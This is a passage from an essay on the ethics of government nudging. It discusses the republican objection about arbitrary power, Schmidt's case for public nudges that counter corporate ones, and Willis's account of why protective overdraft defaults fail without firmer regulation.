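No rewording of the definition's five clauses could answer the republican objection. Two countries could have the same pension default, which workers can leave with one click, but in one an elected parliament debated it and can repeal it, while in the other a general imposed it by decree. The default is a nudge in both countries, since workers see the same form and can leave in the same way. The republican objects only to the general's default, because of his power, which the definition was never meant to regulate.

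Schmidt also argues that worries about uncontrolled power are a reason for more public nudging. Private companies nudge people constantly, usually without explaining how or why, and their customers have little control over it. A government could replace a company's nudge with its own, as when it puts health warnings on cigarette packets. It could counteract one, for instance by adding traffic-light labels to sugary food in healthy-looking packaging. It could also regulate which nudges companies use, for example by requiring stricter default privacy settings on websites.

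The overdraft rule was an attempt of this sort, and it shows how hard it can be for a public nudge to compete with a private one. Willis expects such defaults to fail when companies strongly oppose them and can reach the customer, and when the customer finds the decision confusing and isn't sure what she wants. All of these conditions held for overdrafts. Willis concludes that in such cases a protective default needs firmer regulation to support it. A cap on overdraft fees, for example, would protect a customer whichever box she ticked, but it would be a price control rather than a nudge.
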